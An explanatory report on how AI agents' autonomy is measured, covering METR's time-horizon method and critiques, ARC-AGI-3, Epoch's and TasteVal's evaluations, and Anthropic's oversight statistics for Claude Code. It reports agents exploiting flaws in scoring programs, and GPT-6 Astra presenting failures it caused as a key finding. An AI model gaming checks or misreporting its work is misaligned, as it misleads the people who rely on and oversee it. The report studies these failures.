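METR timed the tasks by paying professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks because it had no usable human times for them. It fixed the length of the RE-Bench problems at eight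 hours and set the pass mark at the average score people had reached in about that time.

The agents then attempt the same tasks with the same tools. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR now runs each model six times per task, or roughly a thousand times in total. Before these runs, staff choose a harness for the model using a separate, smaller set of tasks. Nobody helps the agent during a run, and it works until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens. Each run counts as a success or a failure, so an agent that completes most of an eight-hour task usually scores zero.

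Some runs count as successes only because the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring program, much as the shop's agent might write code that lets through only the twelve trial orders. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. Two careful organisations could score some of these runs differently and so get different horizons from the same set of runs.

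The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

- *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task.
- *t* is the time the task takes a human expert.
- *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- *β* (beta) is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
- *σ* (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

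METR knows *t* for each task and whether each run succeeded, and fits *h* and *β* to those results. When a task is as long as the horizon, the expression in brackets is zero, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios matter, and going from one hour to two lowers the log-odds of success by as much as going from eight to sixteen. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family, such as crosswords of different sizes, so that near-copies don't dominate the result.

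Suppose an agent has a horizon *h* of 8 hours and a *β* of 0.7 per doubling. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which σ equals 0.8, so the expression inside σ must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98 doublings, and halving 8 hours 1.98 times gives about 2 hours.

| Human time | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
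| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

This agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes or less, assuming the curve still holds that far from the middle. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Real models show a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), citing METR's report in *tdko's Shortform*, gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

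The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent. Running a failed task again therefore helps less than one would expect from the 50% figure. But someone who uses an agent regularly can learn which tasks it handles and rely on it for those.

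### What the number leaves out

An agent with an eight-hour horizon may spend much less than eight hours on tasks that take people that long. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can safely leave the agent alone for eight hours. An agent fails half the time at its horizon, and a failure scores zero whether the agent gave up or would have deleted a shop's customer records.

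METR's tasks supply the goal and clear criteria for success, and generally leave the method to the agent. People had completed each of the original 170 tasks at least once from the instructions provided, so a capable person could work out whatever the instructions left out. The time horizon therefore measures capability autonomy after someone has specified the task properly. "Make these tests pass" could be one of METR's tasks, while "Reduce abandoned checkouts" would first need someone to decide what counts as success.

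The people METR timed were also newcomers to the code they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor ten hours might therefore take a programmer who maintains the code between about half an hour and two hours. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR recommends reading its task lengths as the time a new employee or a freelancer would need.

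More detailed instructions can lengthen the horizon considerably. METR describes its tasks as well specified, but Ajeya Cotra, who works there, distinguishes them from jobs with much more precise specifications, such as the C compiler. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on those jobs, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. The agents building the compiler could check their work at every stage, while an agent on a METR task may have only a description of the desired result. A single horizon for each model does not show this difference, which matters a great deal when deciding how much instruction to write.

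### The record from 2019 to 2026

METR changed its tasks in January 2026, so several models have two estimates.

| Model and release | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, revised tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Seconds | Not remeasured |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
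| o3, April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 hours (1.2 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min (2 to 8 hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min (2.8 to 12 hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Not measured | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the revision, which added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and corrected 53, often because instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. That left 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR attributes most of the changes in the table to the new tasks and to chance, but it also switched to different software for running the agents. In a comparison of five models on the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. The horizon for o3 was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new.

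Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249). The horizon grew faster among models released since 2023, doubling every 165 days on METR's original tasks and every 131 days on the revised tasks. The seven-month and four-month figures often cited in discussions of METR's work therefore come from different periods and different tasks.

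By February 2026 the revised tasks were also becoming too easy for the leading models. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on March 3. On May 8 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a new set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people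 on tasks that called for judgement.

Progress has been faster than early forecasts predicted. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and predicted a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. From a one-week horizon, or about 40 hours, a month is about two doublings away, which would take seven to eight months at 3.6 months per doubling. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March she expected more than 100. The new result lies between her two forecasts, although she was forecasting for tasks like those in the old collection.

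### Tidy tasks and messy work

Real work is often messier than METR's tasks, and Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They listed 16 features that make work messy, such as a limited resource, an unfamiliar situation or a need to coordinate with others in real time, and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a point for every feature it had. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among the HCAST tasks, after adjusting for task length, each extra point lowered agents' success rates by about 8 percentage points.

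They found no sign that progress was slower on the messier tasks. Among tasks that took less than an hour, success rates had risen by about 40 percentage points since the start of 2023 in both the messier and the tidier half. This is reasonable evidence against the view that the upward trend comes entirely from tidy problems. It is weaker evidence about work like writing a research paper, which is messier than any task they tested.

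Human time may also predict success less well outside programming. METR has found that time horizons are growing exponentially in several other fields, though their lengths differ widely, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that human time was a poor guide to success in METR's tests of video understanding, and that later research found the same for a broad range of economic tasks. If long tasks are only slightly harder for an agent than short ones, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and the point where it crosses 50% is a poor measure of what the agent can do.

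Some critics think the chart badly misrepresents AI at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real tasks. Part of the gap Naam reports is uncertain, because he compares the companies' data with horizons converted from a different index of AI capability, not with METR's own measurements. But METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and agents' performance fell substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly found that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has for its own employees.

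### Running out of long tasks

To estimate an agent's horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. If an agent solves nearly every task, its horizon is clearly long, but a few of the longest tasks can move the estimate by many hours. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded task collection as nearly saturated.

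The longest tasks also have the least certain lengths. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Cotra accepts that the exact figure for Opus 4.6 means little, but observes that the model solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Choosing those 19 tasks still relies on estimated lengths, but the count doesn't depend on the shape of a curve, and an error of a few hours in a task's length would affect it much less than it would affect the exact figure.

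METR's newest collection has longer tasks, which should help with the shortage, though their lengths are still partly estimated. A deeper problem is that METR wants tasks that people can't easily split up, and Cotra doubts that many such tasks take months. Different people can't usefully write alternate lines of a one-hour code fix. The parts of an eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, keep affecting each other, so one person will probably finish it fastest. Month-long projects often benefit from a written design and a division of labour, and years-long projects almost always do.

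If long projects were just collections of shorter ones, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents acting as managers and handing out the work. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a task by how long it would take a large team, which would distinguish difficult tasks from those that take long only because they contain a lot of work. By that measure, the thousand mathematics problems that METR refuses to count as one long task would take about an hour.

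### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 models. The formula can be rearranged as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where *α* (alpha), which equals *β* log₂ *h*, represents the agent's ability. They replaced log₂ *t* with *f*(log₂ *t*), where *f* is a curve that can bend but never slopes downwards, and used the same *f* and *β* for every model. The results then determine the curve's shape. If METR's assumption were right, it would come out as a straight line.

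The fitted curve was close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than short ones. An agent whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new curves predicted success better than a straight line on all 12 measures when Nguyen and Fithian tested them on tasks left out of the fitting. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

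This weakens comparisons among models of the GPT-4 generation more than the overall trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. Current models passed the flat stretch long ago. The researchers also plotted each model's ability, *α*, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart. METR may thus have measured ability well but given a misleading idea of what part of its time scale means.

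The same problem could recur with longer tasks. A month before METR's November update, Nguyen and Fithian warned that difficulty is not guaranteed to rise in a straight line with human time for newly built tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty levels off there, measured horizons could jump from one week to several with little real improvement in agents, and if it rises steeply, horizons could stall while agents keep getting better. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside any new horizons.

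### How well anyone knows the human times

These estimates depend on how long the tasks take people, and METR's fit treats those times as exact. People typically made only about four attempts at each task, and for 29% of the 228 tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The intervals around the models' time horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

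The individual horizons were less reliable. People vary widely in how long they take on the same task. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by the typical size of that variation, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, and the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 could become about 5 hours or about 28. METR also averages only the times of successful attempts, though someone who works on a task for six hours and fails has shown that it can take more than six hours. Counting failed attempts like this raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR thinks its times are probably too long for real experts, who would already know the code, and correcting for that would lower the horizons.

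The trend holds despite these errors because they affect most models alike. Doubling all the human times would double every horizon but leave the growth rate unchanged. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of their trend than in the horizon of any particular model.

An error that affected short and long tasks differently would change the slope. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems whose completion times people had estimated, not measured. The estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which made the weaker models' horizons look too short and the growth look too fast. They think this is why horizons doubled about every 70 days on those problems, compared with 104 days on their own tasks for models from the same period.

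METR's own times may contain an error of the opposite kind. If METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert, and the best models' horizons would be too low. Real progress would then be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the records needed to do so.

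## Tasks without a stated goal or a checkable answer

METR's tasks state a goal and include a program that scores the result. Plenty of work has no stated goal, or has a clear goal but no program that can check whether the agent reached it. People call both kinds of task open-ended, although a task can be open-ended in one way and not the other.

| | A program can check the result | Only people can judge the result |
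|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Make twelve failing trial orders pass | Write a returns policy that customers will think fair |
| No stated goal | Play an unfamiliar game that ends when the player wins | Read the shop's complaints and do something useful about them |

An agent playing an unfamiliar game can try things until it wins. An agent writing a returns policy knows what the policy is for, but it could write ten drafts without getting any feedback on which one customers would think fair. The result of a task like "reduce abandoned checkouts" is partly checkable. A computer can count abandoned checkouts, but the owner has to judge whether the changes that lowered the count were good for the shop.

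### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an agent can work out an unstated goal. It has 135 small games, 110 of them kept private so that developers can't prepare for them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers, familiar symbols and conventions such as green for "go", so general knowledge gives few clues. Apart from directions on how to reply, the model is told only two things in the official prompt: that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

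In the game ls20, the player has three lives. The first level is deliberately easy. Random key presses would win it once in 355 tries, and winning shows the player what to aim for. Later levels combine what the player learned earlier, and random play almost never wins them. *Memento 3* (2026), which describes an agent that writes and revises its own rulebook for each game, reports that the player can see only its immediate surroundings on the last level.

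The scoring rewards players that learn quickly. For each level that the agent finishes,

level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the number a fairly good human player took. To find *h*, the Foundation had ten members of the public try each game without preparation, ranked those who finished the level, and chose the one in the middle (third out of five, for example). Only moves in the game count as actions, so the agent can think for as long as it likes. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% for the level, and the Foundation stops it once it has taken about five times as many.

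Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5. Suppose an agent matches the human player on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. An agent could get the same score by finishing only the first level of each five-level game, using three to four times as many actions as a person.

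### Help from the harness

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores comes from the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the previous model. MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, writes that this run also used an adapter, which apparently preserved the model's reasoning between steps. The standard setup carries over only the model's reply, so an agent that has worked out what a key does must write it down there or work it out again. If memory is the main difference, the adapter would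 help the model remember without telling it the goal. The 100% would then be good evidence that the model and harness together can discover unstated goals in games like these, though a company using the model in another product may not get the same performance.

A harness can also contain much more direct help. The Foundation hired researchers to write harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tested those harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The harness contained strategies written by people that happened to suit only the first game. Someone who watched only the successful run would have seen an agent that seemed to need no instructions, even though people had supplied part of the method in advance.

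The format in which a model sees a game also matters. *DiG-bench* (2026) includes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being given the rules. Its preview version had scored 0.4% on the official test. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the text versions were not exact copies, so Gemini might still have failed the private games in text form. The Foundation doubts that perception was the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on one game in the original format. Both results suggest that the launch scores understated how well the models of early 2026 could infer a goal.

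The later scores may instead overstate the models' ability. Developers can generate many similar games and train on them, and the Foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. During a test of Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones to make such training less useful. Even so, some of the rise from 0.5% to 79% in eight months could come from practice with this type of game.

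Every ARC-AGI-3 game also has a goal that its designer chose, and the game ends when the player reaches it. But a shop owner who asks an agent to do something useful about complaints may not have decided what would be useful. The agent then has to choose a goal itself, with no built-in signal to confirm that it chose well.

### METR's judgement tasks

People have to judge work that no program can check, which makes tests slower and smaller. The full title of the November report by Kinniment and colleagues includes the claim that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the report's judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

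METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America does not define the bar, but the most likely explanation is that a design can be competent enough to pass without being one that METR would want to run.

The philosophy task is probably the one METR used in September. In its evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) lists a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings. If those ratings are people's opinions, a program can compare the model's scores with them, but a poor match might mean either poor judgement or reasonable disagreement with the raters.

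AI agents can also choose poor measures of success. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR gives no scores for the research task, so it is hard to tell how serious these mistakes were.

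In 2025, METR found that agents did substantially worse under holistic scoring, which considers the work as a whole, than under automatic scoring. In the shop, a repair could let all twelve trial orders go through but leave the code so tangled that the owner's programmer would refuse to use it.

### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Each task had a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

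Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output, and the models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean they could do two thirds of the work. They were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

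One mistake shows why such work is hard to supervise. While running a small pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor would have had to inspect the setup to discover the error, because in the write-up it looked like an interesting result.

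Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and the average score hides some progress because Epoch left out work that AI has already taken over. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task, for example, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Such omissions are sensible in a test of what AI still can't do. In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and again none met the standard.

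### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, a skill researchers often call taste. Its eight AI research problems cover subjects such as selecting training data and modelling people's preferences. The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. The model stops after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Because every model uses the same coding agent, programming skill should make little difference to the scores.

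Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budgets but could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a given score and a model needed 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

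The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. Relative to the expert's best score, it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Progress has therefore been very rapid for someone who wants to match an expert's result with less computing, but slower for someone who wants the best possible result within a fixed budget.

The models also had a weakness like the one in Epoch's pilot experiment. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. *rTaste* (2026), a study of research agents, cites earlier work in which agents were poor at judging when they had enough evidence.

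Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model classify 540 of the submissions that models had chosen as final, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. The human experts produced none either. About 72% of their submissions combined existing methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed an existing component. The lack of invention may therefore come from the tasks or the short budget as much as from the models.

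TasteVal is weaker evidence about uncheckable work than its subject suggests. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the tasks easy to check, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. The tasks specify the research problem, the goal and the test of success, but leave the method open. The agents in *rTaste* instead choose what to test after reading a paper.

A variation on four of the tasks is closer to work that can't be checked. Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it, and took away the practice data and scores. The researchers could still score the final submissions.

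| Model | Multiplier with the scoring method | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

The multiplier fell by roughly half for Opus 5.0 and by somewhat more for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The experts had the scoring method, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with people who also lacked it.

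In almost every run without the scoring method, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a part of its training data that it had set aside, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. A model can thus create its own test of success when it lacks one, but a bad test will misdirect it for the rest of the run.

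### Does reinforcement learning explain the gap?

A common explanation for these results is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts a task many times and the behavior that earns high scores is strengthened. A program can score millions of attempts at a coding problem, but nobody could read and score that many returns policies, and it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was worth pursuing.

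If this explanation is right, progress should be fastest where a program can check the answer, and much of the evidence fits. Epoch AI studied whether AI progress has sped up and found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that harder-to-check work might not have sped up in the same way. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 also fit, since a game registers a win automatically.

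But programming and mathematics are also subjects that AI companies chose to improve, so it is hard to separate the effect of checkable answers from the effect of effort. WeirdML V2, the measure on which Epoch found no acceleration, helps a little, because it consists of unusual machine-learning problems that a program can also score. Epoch suggests that progress did not accelerate there because recent training had not focused on the benchmark's format, in which models have no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data on this benchmark, too little to be confident that nothing changed. If Epoch's explanation is right, an automatic check makes fast progress possible, but companies still have to train for the task.

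The TasteVal variation is closer to a controlled experiment, because it keeps the same problems and removes the check. However, it removes the check while the agent is working, not during the model's training. In training, a check strengthens good methods, and during a task it lets the agent notice a bad idea and drop it. Someone deciding how much instruction to write can't change how a company trained its model, but can often supply a check for the task, such as a few customers who agree to read each draft of the returns policy.

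Missing background is another possible cause. Unlike METR's tasks, most paid work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge that nobody has written down. An employee who has seen an editor reject many cluttered charts has learned something a new agent hasn't. Missing background can't explain everything, since Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples and the result was still cluttered. Better training in judgement and better access to background would probably both help, but the present tests can't show which would help more.

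### Is the gap widening?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do.

In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limited that judgment to verifiable tasks. Naam argues that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could handle inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied, although those extrapolations rely on converted scores. OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

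Other results suggest that models are also improving at open-ended work. Within a year, they went from clearly below METR's bar to slightly above it on a task that only people can judge. Removing the scoring method in TasteVal reduced the multiplier by a similar proportion for Opus 4.5 and the much stronger Opus 5.0. If the gap were widening, the newer model should have lost more, although a test with only four tasks could easily miss this. TasteVal's main result also counts against the claim that models can't make good research decisions, but it is weaker evidence about the gap because a program scores every task.

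METR and Epoch measure progress on different scales. METR measures verifiable work in hours, which can double indefinitely, while Epoch asks a yes-or-no question: could an employee have submitted this work? Suppose a model met 30% of a rubric last year and meets 65% now. Epoch would have rejected its work both times, so a chart of accepted work would show no progress. Later, a small improvement could make the work acceptable on many tasks at once, and the gap would seem to close suddenly.

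The evidence for a gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is growing. Matt Putz, a contributor to METR's November report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A better test would give several generations of models the same open-ended tasks and have the same people judge the results without knowing which model produced them. It would report partial scores and the share of work the judges accepted, and compare both with the same models' progress on verifiable tasks from the same field.

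## How often people have to step in

People don't step in while an agent works on a benchmark, but in ordinary use they pick the tasks, answer the agent's questions and stop it when they don't like what it is doing. Companies that run agents can record all of this, even for work that no program could score. But these records are harder to interpret than benchmark results, because they also depend on what people asked for and how closely they were watching.

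### Five measures

Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to reduce abandoned checkouts and turns on automatic approval, so it can act without asking first. The agent works for 4 minutes, then stops to ask whether it may offer discounts. The owner says no. The agent works for another 20 minutes, until the owner notices it rewriting the wrong page, interrupts and corrects it. The agent then works for 10 more minutes and finishes.

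A turn is one unbroken stretch of work, so this session has three turns, with a median length of 10 minutes. The two interventions are the answer about discounts and the correction. The owner interrupted one of the three turns. The agent finished the task, but it doesn't count as an unaided completion.

| Measure | What it counts | Sense of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Turn length | Time from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or a person interrupts | Exercised |
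| Interventions per session | Human corrections, answers, approvals and interruptions | Exercised (more interventions mean less of it) |
| Automatic approval | Share of sessions in which the agent may act without asking | Granted |
| Interruption rate | Share of turns that a person cuts short | Exercised (more interruptions mean less of it) |
| Unaided completion rate | Share of delegated tasks finished without any intervention | Mostly capability |

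All five measures also depend on things other than the agent's capability. A turn can be long because the job is big or because the model is slow. Interventions may fall because the agent needs less help or because its owner has stopped checking. The unaided completion rate comes closest to measuring capability, but any help a person gives lowers it, even on a task the agent would have finished alone.

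### What Anthropic recorded

Anthropic's February 2026 study used data from Claude Code and the public API. The researchers could study whole sessions in Claude Code, but it is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. The public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products, covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work. However, Anthropic can't reliably link one API request to the next, so the researchers analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls one at a time. Privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying data. Claude classified it, and they checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

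Most turns in Claude Code were short and stayed short. The median varied between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. Only the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January.

It then fell somewhat after mid-January, although the models had not become worse. Anthropic suggests that the mix of sessions may have changed, because Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks. Turns also get shorter when models are faster or when an agent starts subagents, which work on several parts of a job at once. The measure is a poor guide to what agents can do, because it can fall when a product becomes more popular or its model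 becomes faster.

Anthropic's own staff are a steadier population to study. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. This is better evidence than turn length because it includes both how much people helped and how the work turned out. But the success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, and the intervention figure is an average per session, so the sessions with fewer interventions may not be the ones that went better.

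Among outside users, those with more experience used automatic approval about twice as often as beginners, but they also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. This is likely because users who approve every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, while those who let the agent run have to stop it. Anthropic reads the higher rate as a sign of active monitoring, though it accepts that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

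The study also compares different people. It includes only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when it appeared had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Following the same users over time would separate the effect of experience from existing differences between users.

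The API data give a broader but rougher idea of how closely people supervise agents. Claude judged that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper bound, as are the figures for simple and complex tasks (87% and 67%). When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none, for example because the agent was processing a message that someone had written earlier.

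The sample also counts actions instead of agents, so an agent that makes a thousand small edits to a program contributes a thousand times as much as one that sends a single email. Anthropic could see only what passed through its own system, so a customer might review everything afterwards, or run the whole thing as a test, without Anthropic knowing.

### Who stops the work, and why

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for these stops and interruptions, based on 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and published the most common ones.

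| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it a technical detail it lacked | 32% |
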